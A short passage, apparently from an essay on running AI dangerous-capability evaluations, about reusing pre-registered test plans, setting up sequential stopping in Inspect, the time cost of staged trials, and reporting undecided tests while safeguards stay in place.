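Most of the plan carries over from one model to the next, so the paperwork should slow urgent safety work less than developers may fear. An evaluator can write the plan once, change the model version each time, and let the software log the rest. Setting up optstop takes a few lines of configuration in Inspect. Keeping this work short matters because a new model can arrive with only days left for testing, and AISI acknowledges that rapid release cycles leave less time for evaluations even as evaluations become longer.

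Ling and colleagues note that sequential testing can take longer because each stage has to finish before the next begins. If an evaluator can run 1,000 trials at once in two hours, ten rounds of 100 could take 20 hours. When time is scarcer than money, it may be better to run the whole fixed sample at once.

An evaluator does not have to finish the test before acting on a danger. If a model completes a dangerous task and the evaluator can reproduce the result, the developer can add safeguards that day. The error limits matter most when a developer wants to release a model without safeguards. If the deadline comes before the test is finished, the evaluator should report the test as undecided, and the developer can keep the safeguards in place until the remaining trials are done.
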